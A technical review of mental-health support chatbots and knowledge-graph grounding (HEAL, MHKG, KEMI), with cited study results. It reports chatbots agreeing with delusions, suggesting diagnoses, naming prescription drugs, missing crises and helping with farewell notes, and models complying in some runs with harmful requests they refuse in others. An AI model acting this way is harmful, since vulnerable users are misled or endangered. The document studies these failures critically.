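# Grounding mental-health chatbots in expert-built knowledge graphs

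## What a knowledge graph is and what can go wrong in a support chatbot

A mental-health chatbot is a program that talks with people, usually in writing, about their distress. Some companies build chatbots only for this, but millions of people also bring their troubles to general ones such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Professional help is scarce. The worldwide median is 13 mental-health workers per 100,000 people, according to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026). An emotional-support conversation aims to relieve a person's distress and help with the problem behind it, without offering diagnosis or treatment.

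Today's chatbots run on large language models, which *The Opportunities and Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health* (Lawrence, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) defines as models trained on very large data sets to predict sequences of language. Without grounding, such a model answers only from what it learned in training. Grounding is an attempt to base replies on firmer knowledge, which the chatbot looks up or its designers prescribe. This knowledge can be stored in a knowledge graph, a collection of facts in which labelled links connect items such as a symptom and a coping step. In the most careful version, mental-health professionals have chosen or checked each fact. How much grounding could help depends on what the chatbot gets wrong without it.

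### Why the same message draws different replies

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token it knows, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks a token by a weighted random draw. Then it adds the token to the text and starts again. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is usually

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

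where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the developer chooses. Suppose the reply so far reads "You could try" and only "talking", "walking" and "resting" are in the running, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5 "talking" rises to 87% and "resting" drops below 2%. Each draw also changes the text from which the model computes the next scores, so one different word near the start can send the whole reply elsewhere.

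Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, sent 30 suicide-related questions to five chatbots, asking each question 100 times through each chatbot's API and 100 times through its app, and collected 30,000 replies. About 70% of the replies answered the question directly. When the message disclosed suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, one reply gave crisis numbers and urged the user to call at once, while another opened by apologizing that it could not help with self-harm. Those two replies may come from different products, but replies also vary within a single model. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes models that refuse a harmful request in one run and obey the same request in another.

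In Cantor's data, 4.6% of replies to the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous were direct on the consumer websites, compared with 24.8% through the programming interface that outside developers use. The websites can add their own instructions and filters, but a team that builds a support chatbot on the programming interface has to supply those protections itself.

Turning the temperature down to nearly zero makes replies far more repeatable, but it does nothing to make them right. The model would give the same bad advice every time. As *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, points out, the text they learned from is largely uncurated, and they can repeat its errors with great confidence. (The argument that retrieval also reduces the randomness goes with KEMI, a system that looks up a similar case before replying.)

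### The kinds of harm

False facts are the easiest harm to define. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no support in its sources. In *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's Llama 3.3 model 2,075 artificial but realistic questions and had three annotators label each answer. They found hallucinations in 6.5% of answers overall and in 10.9% of answers about specific medications.

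Such errors are hard to catch afterwards. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) reports on 55 people who looked for false or missing content in chatbot replies. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of errors a reader catches with the share of the reader's flags that are correct, was 0.536 out of 1, even after the researchers dropped the weakest annotators. The nine licensed mental-health providers scored 0.426. Nine people are too few to compare professions, but the low scores overall are a reason to check facts before they go into a reply.

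A chatbot can also overstep its role without saying anything false. In *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) based their standard on mental health first aid, a set of guidelines under which laypeople should not diagnose. They gave eight models short statements about symptoms of depression and anxiety, ranging from none to severe, and a team member with training in psychology read 336 of the replies. On average, 23.5% suggested that the user might have a clinical condition. All eight models did this, from Claude Haiku 4.5 in 7.1% of its replies (3 of 42) to Gemma 3 12B in 45.2% (19 of 42). With only 42 replies per model, the exact ranking is uncertain.

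Medication advice raises the same problem. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,055 replies from 41 models to 19 vignettes, short written cases of the kind researchers use to test clinicians. When a vignette in the patient's own voice described binge eating and asked about medication, 79% of replies recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only drug that US regulators have approved for the condition. A fact-check would find no error in that recommendation. Replies to patients and caregivers gave a dose in only 4 of 265 mentions. Across all replies, 85% advised seeing a professional, but only 11% included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. A store of true facts does not settle whether a chatbot should name a prescription drug to a distressed stranger at all, because that is a question about the chatbot's role.

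A chatbot that misses a crisis fails by leaving out help the person needs. In the study by Ni and colleagues, 36.2% of answers about crisis and suicidality left out guidance that the annotators judged necessary, while only 4.3% contained a hallucination. A test for false statements alone would have ranked this topic fourth-safest of the ten, although it had by far the highest rate of omissions. Crises are hard to catch partly because people often only hint at them. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that every model they tested handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly.

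Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found that recent models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide outright (Axios, 2026, *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*). Most would still help with a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent, sometimes while suggesting in the same reply that the user seek support.

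Other crisis failures are much simpler. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes a test in which most chatbots gave American emergency numbers, and only just over half found the right number even after researchers told them the location. A checked list of numbers by country would fix that, if kept up to date.

Agreement with harmful beliefs is harder to spot in any single reply. *A review of the explainability and safety of conversational agents* (Sarkar, Gaur and colleagues, 2023) lists it among known dangers as the "yea-sayer" effect. The most detailed evidence comes from an audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. They had a language model play the user in conversations with nine chatbots released in 2024 and 2025. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive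 disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan. They ran each of the 30 resulting profiles three times with each chatbot, which produced 810 conversations of at most ten turns. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk.

Concerning behavior was worst with the simulated users prone to psychosis or mania, and it increased as conversations went on. Many of the replies would have been kind in another setting. Validation comforts most people, but it can strengthen a delusion, and reassurance can help an anxious person keep avoiding what they fear. Newer models generally scored better than their predecessors, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) score at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Because Claude models had also played the user and the judge, the team retested Sonnet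 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, which was still better than any rival's.

Scores from repeated runs of the same profile and chatbot had an intraclass correlation of 0.75, which means that roughly three quarters of the variation was between different pairings of profile and chatbot, and a quarter was between repeats of the same pairing. Most of the bad behavior was therefore systematic, and less random sampling would not have removed it. When the team replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a calmer one and let the conversation continue, the chatbot's replies were safer over the next five turns.

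The simulated users were trying to provoke failures. The University of Oxford, whose researchers helped lead the work, warns that these numbers are not rates of harm in everyday use.

### A graph with six nodes

In a knowledge graph each node stands for one thing, and each labelled link states how one node relates to another. A triple is a single fact, written as node, link, node. Here is an invented graph with six nodes and five triples:

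| Node | Link | Node |
|---|---|---|
| job loss | can lead to | worry at night |
| worry at night | can cause | poor sleep |
| poor sleep | responds to | fixed rising time |
| job loss | can lead to | hopelessness |
| hopelessness | calls for | question about suicidal thoughts |

Job loss is a stressor, the fixed rising time is a coping step, and the question about suicidal thoughts is a safety rule. Because the triples share nodes, a program can chain them to get from job loss to the fixed rising time in three links, although no single triple mentions both. A well-kept graph also records provenance, which is where each fact came from and who approved it. For example, the coping step might be stored with the names of an insomnia guideline and the psychologist who checked it, along with the date.

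Now suppose a user writes, "I got laid off in March and I'm up till four most nights. What's the point."

The program first has to match the message to nodes. Searching for exact words fails because neither "job loss" nor "poor sleep" appears in the message. Programs commonly convert the message and the node names into vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The program then keeps the nodes whose vectors point most nearly the same way as the message's. "Laid off" should then match job loss, and "up till four" should match poor sleep. "What's the point" might match hopelessness or nothing.

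The program then retrieves triples by starting at the matched nodes and following their links. If it matched job loss but missed hopelessness, and follows links for only one step, it retrieves the fact that job loss can lead to hopelessness but doesn't reach the safety rule. A second step would reach the rule, but then the chatbot may ask everyone who mentions losing a job about suicide. In a graph with thousands of nodes, the second step also brings in a lot of irrelevant material.

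Finally, the program writes the triples out as text and sends them to the language model with the user's message. The model samples its reply word by word, as before. A good reply might acknowledge the layoff, ask directly about suicidal thoughts, and leave the advice about getting up at a set hour until the answer is clear. This basic design doesn't force the model to use the triples. In stricter designs, a program chooses the next step and the model only generates the wording.

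Grounding should help most with factual errors. It can help in a crisis if the program matches the user's message to the right part of the graph, but matching is weakest on the indirect hints that models already handle badly. Preventing overstepping requires rules about conduct, which a graph can store but somebody has to write. Agreement with harmful beliefs looks hardest to prevent, because a program that looks up each message separately can't detect a belief growing stronger over eight turns.

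### Retrieval, graphs and experts

A collection of documents could serve much the same purpose as a graph. The advice about rising times could be in a leaflet on insomnia, and the chatbot could retrieve the relevant paragraph, including qualifications that a bare triple omits (for whom, for how long, when to stop). A graph makes the relations explicit, so a program can follow them and a reviewer can correct a single fact, but a person or program first has to break the knowledge into pieces. If a chatbot with a graph outperforms the same model closed-book, retrieval may have helped, but the comparison doesn't show whether the graph format did. To test the format, researchers would have to give another chatbot the same content as plain text.

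Knowledge graphs also differ in where their facts come from. In an expert-built graph, mental-health professionals chose the nodes and links or checked them one by one. A mined graph is built by software that extracts facts from text such as forum posts or research papers. The two can look identical in a table. But people on forums do write that a drink helps them sleep, so a mined graph could easily contain "poor sleep, responds to, alcohol". Expert checking should remove that triple, but it won't settle every dispute, because experts also disagree. In the 810-conversation audit, two clinicians' ratings of the same exchange correlated at only 0.41. An expert-built graph therefore records the judgment of particular experts, which is another reason to keep their names in it.

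Three questions apply to every system of this kind. Does the grounding make replies safer, for which people, and compared with what? How many professional hours does it take to select, check and correct the facts, and to update them when guidelines or phone numbers change? Who can obtain the graph? A team that cannot get an expert-built graph in its users' language has to build one, settle for a mined graph or ordinary documents, or let the model answer from its training alone.

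## HEAL: a graph of support conversations mined from Reddit

HEAL is a graph, mined from Reddit, of the troubles people post about and the replies strangers give them. Welivita and Pu (2022), two computer scientists at EPFL in Lausanne, built it to improve on the empathetic chatbots of the time, which commonly answered almost any trouble with a stock phrase like "I am sorry to hear that". *HEAL* condenses about a million accounts of distress, and the replies to them, into 22,000 nodes and 104,000 links. Some later work treats the graph as professional knowledge, which is hard to justify because its replies come from strangers on Reddit.

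### From forum threads to nodes

The same group describes its raw material most fully in *Empathetic Response Generation for Distress Support* (Yeh, Welivita and Pu, 2023), a paper on a companion data set called RED (Reddit Emotional Distress). The team downloaded English threads from eight Reddit forums, three of which (r/depression, r/offmychest and r/SuicideWatch) supplied 95% of the conversations. They kept one exchange per thread, between the original poster and a single commenter. They deleted web links and replaced numerals with a placeholder. They also ran the commenters' messages through a profanity filter and, if a reply scored above 0.95, removed it and everything after it.

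HEAL's conversations probably went through the same cleaning, which has the side effect of removing crisis-line numbers and links to clinics from commenters' replies. The profanity filter catches swearing but would miss a polite suggestion to stop taking one's medication.

The team then grouped posts about the same trouble. A program turned each opening post into a vector and merged the most similar posts into clusters, then the most similar clusters into larger ones, until none were similar enough to merge. The team tried eight similarity thresholds and chose 0.85 after inspecting ten random clusters. This produced 4,363 clusters, the same number as the stressors in HEAL, so the stressors almost certainly come from this clustering.

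The program searched all of the "million narratives", but only 47,109 posts, or 4.93%, ended up in a cluster, and the stressors are based on those posts. HEAL covers common problems described in common words well, but it may have nothing close to an unusual situation.

The program named each cluster using words that were frequent in it and rare in the others. Many of the topics are clear, such as anxiety attacks, weight gain and failing college, but others are unclear, such as the stressor labeled "parents, tell, telling, bring, open".

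*Knowledge-enhanced Mixed-initiative Dialogue System for Emotional Support Conversations* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduces KEMI, a chatbot built on HEAL, gives the number of nodes for four of HEAL's five node types. The figure for the fifth type, feedback, comes from subtracting those four from the total of 22,000.

| Node type | What it holds | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Stressor | the cause of the distress | 4,363 |
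| Expectation | a question that posters often ask | 3,050 |
| Response | a common type of reply | 13,416 |
| Feedback | how posters react to a reply | roughly 1,000 |
| Affective state | an emotion or a conversational intent | 41 |

HEAL links each stressor to the questions, or "expectations", that people with that stressor raised, and links each expectation to the responses it drew. The part of HEAL that KEMI uses has 9,801 links between stressors and expectations and 26,628 between expectations and responses, but none directly between stressors and responses. A program that starts at "failing college" therefore has to go through a question that people with other stressors also asked, such as how to tell one's parents, and may return a reply that somebody wrote about a different problem.

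The affective states also seem to come from software. *A Dialogue Dataset Containing Emotional Support for People in Distress* (Yeh, 2022) labeled the Reddit messages using a classifier with 32 emotions and 9 intents, such as questioning or sympathizing, which add up to HEAL's 41 states. When Yeh and colleagues checked 100 of the labels by hand, 64% were right, which is far better than chance with so many categories but still leaves about one label in three wrong.

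### Did HEAL give better replies?

Welivita and Pu used HEAL to answer single messages and compared its replies with those of baseline models, using automatic measures and human raters. HEAL's replies were more diverse, empathetic and reliable. The gain in diversity is not very surprising, since HEAL stores 13,416 types of reply and the models it was meant to improve on tended to give repetitive replies. We can't judge from these three qualities whether a clinician would have approved the advice.

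Yeh and colleagues trained four chatbots directly on RED, without a graph. Crowdworkers then rated the chatbots' replies to 200 posts as good, okay or bad by how empathetically appropriate they were. The best model, MEED, got 83% good ratings and no bad ones. So a model can learn to sound kind from forum conversations alone, at least to crowdworkers reading one reply at a time.

A model could sound kind without much understanding of the post. When a poster worried about a falling-out with a best friend, MEED asked how long the two had been together, as if they were a couple. Another of the four models, which the team had pushed toward stronger expressions of empathy, wrote replies about four times as long. Raters called 42% of them good and 31% bad, and the team suspected that repetition lowered the ratings.

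### How Reddit became "experts"

Neither the abstract of the HEAL paper nor that of Welivita's doctoral thesis, *Empathetic Conversational Agents for Distress Support* (2023), mentions a clinician. Welivita describes building the graph from peer-support forums before comparing how laypeople and professionals respond to distress. Nothing suggests that professionals checked HEAL's nodes one by one.

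HEAL's makers have been open about this, elsewhere calling it a graph built from "peer-support responses from Reddit". Other papers are less clear about its origin. Deng and colleagues describe HEAL in nearly the same words as its own abstract, but with "curated from mental health support conversations" in place of "curated from Reddit". They write in their limitations section that their method needs a graph "constructed by experts or knowledgeable workers", and that professional knowledge matters a great deal for safety. A reader would reasonably conclude that HEAL meets that requirement. *Towards Explainable and Safe Conversational Agents for Mental Health*, a 2023 survey, lists HEAL as a source of knowledge drawn from "distress conversations", which is accurate but doesn't specify who was talking.

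HEAL's closest thing to a quality check is the poster's reaction. Welivita and Pu looked for patterns of reply that led to emotional relief, and posters in RED express far more positive emotion in their second message than in their first. But Yeh found that most of the conversations end after two turns, so most posters never react, and those who felt worse may have left. Relief is also a poor measure of safety, because a person with a delusion may be grateful to a stranger who confirms it.

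### What peers write and what counselors write

The same researchers later compared forum replies with those of professional counselors, a useful check before trusting the forum replies. In *Curating a Large-Scale Motivational Interviewing Dataset using Peer Support Forums*, Welivita and Pu (2022) took 1,000 conversations from RED and 1,000 answers from CounselChat, a website where counselors answer questions from the public. They hired 12 people trained in counseling to label each sentence of the replies. The labels came mostly from motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that draws out a person's own reasons for change and avoids pressing advice on them.

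Two labelers agreed on only 41% of sentences at first, because some labels are hard to tell apart, and judges then settled most of the rest. As shares of all labeled sentences, the main results are these:

| What the sentence does | Counselors | Peers |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information | 37.8% | 16.9% |
| Talks about the writer's own life or feelings | 1.8% | 16.9% |
| Expresses compassion or sympathy | 4.3% | 11.3% |
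| Encourages or praises | 4.4% | 7.2% |
| Advises with permission | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| Advises without permission | 14.7% | 12.1% |
| Gives orders | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| Confronts or criticizes | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Warns | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The last four rows are the behaviors that motivational interviewing discourages. They add up to nearly the same percentage for counselors (21.6%) and peers (21.3%). Welivita and Pu compared raw counts and concluded that counselors ask more questions and reflect people's feelings back more often. That is true per conversation, but the counselors also wrote about a third more sentences, and the difference disappears when measured as a share of sentences.

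A chatbot can learn from peers, who offer more sympathy and encouragement than professionals and have often been through the same trouble themselves. The big gap between the two groups is in information, where a chatbot most needs a professional source. The labels also describe only the manner of a reply, so a peer who writes that quitting antidepressants cold turkey worked for them is labeled as just talking about their own life.

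About one peer sentence in six is self-disclosure, such as "I went through this too." This can comfort a person when another person writes it, but a chatbot that reuses it makes a false statement about itself, even if the original story is true and the reply is grounded in the graph.

Some stories are risky for particular readers. In one example from RED, a commenter with psychosis recalls shouting at a former best friend for "gangstalking" them (taking part in organized secret harassment). Welivita and Pu cite a warning by the linguist Rachael Tatman that even a stock phrase like "You're not alone" may comfort someone with depression but frighten someone with paranoia. Checking each reply by itself would miss this harm, because it depends on who receives the reply.

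Whether peer replies count as expert knowledge depends on the subject. They are evidence of what people in distress ask and what others find natural to say, and forum users may well know more about this than clinicians do. But forum users have no special authority on medication, diagnosis or suicide risk, and a graph that stores both kinds of reply in the same type of node gives a program no way to tell them apart. Yeh and colleagues urge caution in training support systems directly on these conversations, because the people replying are not professionals.

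Professionals could still check HEAL. Deng and colleagues suggest that its users filter out harmful content before using it. The labeling study gives a rough idea of how much time and money that would take. Labelers spent about 30 minutes on each batch of ten conversations and earned $10 per batch. Two people labeled every batch, so the first round took about 200 hours and cost about $4,000 before bonuses. At the same pace per sentence, two counselors could label HEAL's 13,416 responses in about 155 hours of combined work, if each response is about a sentence long. Judging safety is slower than labeling style, and the counselors would also have to check which troubles each response connects to. Even so, a first pass looks affordable for a funded project.

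In *Boosting Distress Support Dialogue Responses with Motivational Interviewing Strategy*, Welivita and Pu (2023) took another approach and rewrote peers' replies in a more professional style. They report good rephrasings that keep the original content. Such rephrasing can turn an order into a suggestion, but because the content stays the same, it can't fix bad advice.

### MHKG: links without labels

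A year after HEAL, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2023) at the University of Notre Dame and the University of Washington built MHKG, a much bigger graph that relied even less on human judgment. In *Improving Mental Health Support Response Generation with Event-based Knowledge Graph*, they took their nodes from ASER, an existing graph of short descriptions of events and states. They kept descriptions that contained at least two words from a list of 1,304 mental-health keywords and closely resembled sentences in their Reddit collection. A typical node is "You need to see a therapist." Merging paraphrases left 121,000 nodes.

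Two nodes get a link if sentences resembling them appear close together in the same Reddit reply, and the link's weight is the number of times this happens. This produces 34.6 million links, or about 286 per node. The links have no labels like "can cause" or "responds to". They show only that people tend to write two things near each other, which is much weaker than a fact that a clinician could approve or reject. The source material is also broader than one might expect for a support chatbot, since about 77,000 of the 1.7 million replies came from r/psychonaut, a forum about psychedelic drugs.

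The experiment is more useful than the graph. Tong and colleagues had a small language model, DialoGPT, write the next sentence of a Reddit reply. One version received only the previous sentences. Others also received either the 10 or 20 highest-ranked neighbors of the matching node, or a "ground-truth" neighbor, meaning one that matched what the human wrote next. The plain model scored 0.172 on BLEU-1, which measures how many words the output shares with the human's sentence. The score was 0.167 with ten neighbors, 0.175 with twenty, and 0.348 with the ground-truth neighbor.

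Four raters, one of them from psychology, saw a similar pattern. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated supportiveness at 3.06 for the plain model, 3.14 with twenty neighbors and 3.38 with the ground-truth neighbor. Empathy fell from 3.23 to 2.99 with twenty neighbors. A chatbot in use has no human reply to consult, so the versions with ordinary neighbors are the realistic ones, and they barely helped. The graph often contained useful material that the program couldn't find.

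### What became of the two graphs

Both graphs are best treated as history, since there is little sign that anyone still maintains them. HEAL is now used mainly as KEMI's store of cases. Newer projects use similar material in other ways. *RedditESS* (2025) trains language models on Reddit comments that it classes as effective support. The peers' words become part of the model, so nobody can look up a single bad reply and delete it. *CounselPlex* (2026), a counseling model, replaces keyword clusters like HEAL's with a prompt that has GPT-4.1 name the person's main stressor in at most seven words. A label such as "Friend falling out" is easier to check than a cluster such as "parents, tell, telling, bring, open".

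## KEMI: retrieving a similar case before replying

KEMI is a chatbot that looks up a case in HEAL, the graph mined from Reddit, before it answers. Deng and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Alibaba's DAMO Academy presented it in 2023. The name stands for "knowledge-enhanced mixed-initiative". In a mixed-initiative conversation, either side can take the lead, so a supporter sometimes just sympathizes and sometimes leads by asking about the problem or suggesting a step. In the human conversations the team analyzed, leading early failed to calm people, probably because questions made them go over their troubles, but leading helped more toward the end.

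The team hoped a similar case would help the chatbot decide when to lead the conversation and give it something specific to say. They also argued it would make replies safer, but their experiments did not test this.

### Finding a case

A user's latest message is often too short to search with, so KEMI first expands it with guesses about the person who wrote it. The guesses come from COMET, a small language model that Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues introduced in *COMET* (2019). They trained it on two collections of commonsense facts. One of them, ATOMIC, holds 877,000 triples about everyday events, such as the fact that a person who goes to the store needs to drive there first. Given the first node and the link of a triple, COMET generates the last node. It can therefore make guesses about events that are not in ATOMIC, but nobody has checked the text it generates.

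KEMI uses COMET to generate five guesses and compares each with one type of HEAL node. It compares the message itself with HEAL's expectations, which are questions that posters often ask. The accuracy figures below come from crowdworkers who judged COMET's single best guess for 100 everyday events.

| COMET's guess | Judged plausible | HEAL node type KEMI compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| How the person feels about the event | 92.2% | affective state |
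| Why the person would cause the event | 89.6% | stressor |
| What the person wants to do next | 89.4% | response |
| What the person had to do first | 85.6% | response |
| What effect the event has on the person | 53.0% | response |

If these errors were independent, all five guesses would be right for only about one event in three. Messages about distress are also longer and vaguer than "X goes to the store", so COMET probably does worse on them.

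In the second row, Deng and colleagues treat the guessed intention as the cause of the user's trouble and use it to look for a stressor. This is a further problem because an intention is a purpose, and people do not intend to lose their jobs or their friends.

KEMI then turns the message, the guesses and the nodes into vectors. For each of the four node types it finds the nearest nodes, and it joins the ones that HEAL links together into small subgraphs with one node of each type. HEAL contains more than two million such subgraphs, too many to score one by one for every message. Each candidate gets the score

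$$\text{Sim} = f(u, e_{\text{exp}}) + f(c_{\text{react}}, e_{\text{aff}}) + f(c_{\text{intent}}, e_{\text{str}}) + f(c_{\text{want, need, effect}}, e_{\text{resp}})$$

where $u$ is the message, each $c$ is a guess from COMET (the last three joined together), each $e$ is a node in the subgraph, and $f$ measures how similar two texts are. The four terms count equally. In the experiments KEMI kept only the subgraph with the highest total.

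Take the earlier example of the user who lost a job in March, lies awake until four and asks what the point is. Suppose COMET guesses that this person feels sad, intends to find work, wants to sleep, needed to go to bed and gets tired. All the nodes and numbers here are invented:

| Term | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | "How do I go on?" 0.55 | "Why can't I sleep?" 0.60 |
| Affective state | sad, 0.80 | sad, 0.80 |
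| Stressor | losing a job, 0.50 | exam stress, 0.30 |
| Response | ask about suicidal thoughts, 0.30 | suggest a fixed bedtime, 0.60 |
| Total | 2.15 | 2.30 |

Case B scores higher, although it is about a student before exams, because COMET's inferences were mostly about sleep. KEMI discards case A, including its question about suicide. No term in the score gives extra weight to safety. A slightly different wording could add 0.2 to case A's first term and reverse the result.

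Many of the two million subgraphs that Deng and colleagues describe as actual cases probably don't correspond to any real conversation, because HEAL's nodes stand for whole clusters of posts and replies.

### From case to reply

BlenderBot-small, a model with 90 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), writes the reply. The 8-billion-parameter models that researchers now treat as small have about ninety times as many. BlenderBot-small receives a description of the user's situation, the conversation, COMET's guesses and the four HEAL nodes as a single text of at most 160 tokens, or roughly 120 words. Conversations in the main test average about 30 turns, so the model receives only a small part of a long one.

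The model first writes the name of a support strategy, such as asking a question or providing a suggestion, and then the reply. It learned to do both from human conversations in which each supporter's turn had a strategy label. The named strategy influences the reply's wording but does not guarantee that the reply carries it out.

One of the paper's examples shows the whole process. A woman's circle of six close friends is falling apart during the pandemic. Two of them are arguing, the group can only meet by video call, and she wants to help them both. After some encouragement, she asks the supporter what to say to one of them.

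KEMI retrieved the affective state "sad", the response "You just need to give her time to understand that" and the stressor "parents, tell, telling, bring, open", a word cluster that seems to be about telling one's parents something difficult. KEMI replied, "I think you should give her time and space", and added that this would help the friend understand the user's feelings. The human supporter had also recommended time and space. MISC, another chatbot that uses COMET but not HEAL, told the user to say that she was trying to help, and then repeated itself.

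So KEMI gave the best of the machine replies using a case about a different problem. The mismatch makes sense because KEMI searches with only the latest message, which didn't mention friends. The paper also shows the guesses that MISC got from COMET, including the intention "to be heard". If KEMI got the same guess, a cluster full of words like "tell" and "open" would naturally rank first.

Giving someone time is reasonable advice for a quarrel or a difficult talk with a parent. It would be terrible advice if "her" were a friend who had just talked about killing herself, but the search might well return the same node, because the message would still be "What should I say to her?" A reviewer can at least see in the log which nodes the advice came from, which isn't possible with a closed-book model.

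### What the tests found

Deng and colleagues tested KEMI on two sets of existing conversations. ESConv contains 1,300 emotional-support conversations between crowdworkers, with eight strategies. MI contains 284 sessions of motivational interviewing, with ten types of counselor behavior. The models wrote the next reply at each point and the team compared it with what the human had written, so no person in distress talked with KEMI.

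Strategy F1 measures how well a model predicts the human's strategy, with rare strategies counting as much as common ones. BLEU-2 measures shared words and word pairs, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that both replies contain in the same order. Higher is better for all three. BlenderBot-Joint is the same small model, also trained to name a strategy, but without COMET or HEAL.

| Model | ESConv: F1 | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L | MI: F1 | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L |
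|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot-Joint | 19.23 | 5.52 | 15.51 | 22.66 | 7.28 | 16.41 |
| MISC | 19.89 | 7.62 | 16.40 | 22.68 | 7.75 | 17.11 |
| KEMI | 24.66 | 8.31 | 17.05 | 25.91 | 8.52 | 18.00 |

KEMI scored highest on both sets. The MI result is notable because knowledge from a forum helped to predict what counselors did. But the overlap scores are weak evidence of quality. *PRCCF* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a later chatbot, lists published ESConv results for ChatGPT of 4.53 on BLEU-2 and 13.19 on ROUGE-L, well below KEMI's. A model with 90 million parameters is unlikely to give better support than ChatGPT, so the gap probably arises because ChatGPT doesn't phrase its support the way crowdworkers do.

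The human comparison is better evidence. Three annotators, whose training the paper does not describe, compared replies for 100 ESConv conversations. Overall, KEMI won 62% of comparisons with BlenderBot-Joint, lost 18% and tied the rest. It did best at identifying the user's problem (50% wins, 12% losses) and led on suggestions (52% wins, 26% losses). The two were almost level on fluency, so KEMI did not win just by writing smoother sentences. KEMI won 70% of comparisons with MISC and lost 18%.

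These comparisons don't show how much HEAL contributed, because BlenderBot-Joint lacks COMET as well as HEAL, and MISC has a different design. The annotators also didn't judge whether replies were dangerous, and no other part of the study measured a safety outcome.

To separate the effects, the team removed parts of KEMI and reran the ESConv test. They also tested a version with "oracle" knowledge, the HEAL candidate whose words best matched the human's reply.

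| Version | Strategy F1 | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full KEMI | 24.66 | 8.31 | 17.05 |
| Without COMET | 23.26 | 7.60 | 16.47 |
| Without HEAL | 19.99 | 7.98 | 16.92 |
| Without knowledge of feelings | 22.68 | 8.22 | 16.98 |
| Without knowledge of causes | 23.14 | 8.16 | 16.92 |
| Without knowledge of coping | 20.24 | 7.62 | 16.64 |
| With oracle knowledge | 32.38 | 18.45 | 28.01 |

Without HEAL, strategy F1 drops almost to MISC's level, while ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording matches the human's, falls by only 0.13. HEAL mostly helped KEMI decide what kind of reply to give, such as a question or a suggestion. COMET's unchecked guesses improved the wording match more than HEAL did.

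Removing knowledge of causes, which includes the stressor, also did little damage. Removing knowledge of coping, which includes the retrieved response, did much more. If KEMI worked by finding someone with the same problem, the stressor would probably matter most. KEMI may instead be using HEAL largely as a supply of typical replies, as it did for the quarreling friends.

A version with randomly chosen subgraphs would have tested this, but the team did not run one. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) later included such a control in *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue*. They gave a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, a memory of support strategies and measured the emotional state of simulated users. The average score was 70.5 without the memory, 82.9 with well-matched entries and 76.3 with random ones, so nearly half of the benefit came from having any strategies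 to read. With the most negative simulated users, though, random entries lowered the score from 55.5 to 52.8, which suggests that a bad match can do harm in the hardest conversations.

KEMI's search often missed knowledge in the graph that was close to what the human supporter said. In the oracle test, the model received the HEAL candidate closest to the human's reply, and its BLEU-2 score more than doubled, so it could use such knowledge when given it. Tong and colleagues found the same with MHKG. The size of the gain is misleading, however, because the team chose the oracle knowledge for sharing words with the human's reply and then scored the model on sharing words with that reply. The rise in strategy F1 from 24.66 to 32.38 is less circular, although a text that resembles the human's reply also reveals its strategy. The oracle test shows how far KEMI was from imitating the human supporters,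 who were not always right.

The paper's only measure of how a user might feel comes from a simulation. A language model played the user and answered each reply, and a classifier rated the distress in the answer from 1 to 5. KEMI's replies lowered the distress rating by 0.11 on average, the same as the human supporters' replies, compared with 0.02 to 0.07 for the other chatbots. The tie with human supporters is weak evidence, because the team trained the simulated user on all of ESConv, including the test conversations, so its training data contained these people's actual reactions to the human supporters.

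### Does retrieval make replies less random?

Deng and colleagues call KEMI a step toward safer support systems because people can filter harmful information out of the graph before using it. They also say that the retrieved knowledge makes the model's output less random and guides it toward more positive replies, and that the program that rates distress could also serve as an alarm and hand the conversation to a psychologist. Welivita and Pu had made a stronger claim in their paper on HEAL, writing that reasoning over knowledge graphs is seen as "fail-safe" compared with models that don't use them.

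The randomness claim could be tested directly by sending KEMI the same message many times, with and without HEAL, and comparing how much the replies vary. The team didn't do this, but they did report perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the human's actual words. A perplexity of 16 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens each time. If a model's probabilities are about right, perplexity also indicates how widely it spreads its own choices. KEMI's perplexity was 15.92 with HEAL and 16.08 without it, a difference of 1%, so by this rough measure the graph hardly reduced the randomness.

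Better retrieval or a more obedient model might reduce it more, so the argument is worth examining in general. Let $q$ be the user's message, $K$ the retrieved knowledge and $r$ the reply. For any chatbot that retrieves before it writes,

$$p(r \mid q) = \sum_K p(r \mid q, K)\, p(K \mid q)$$

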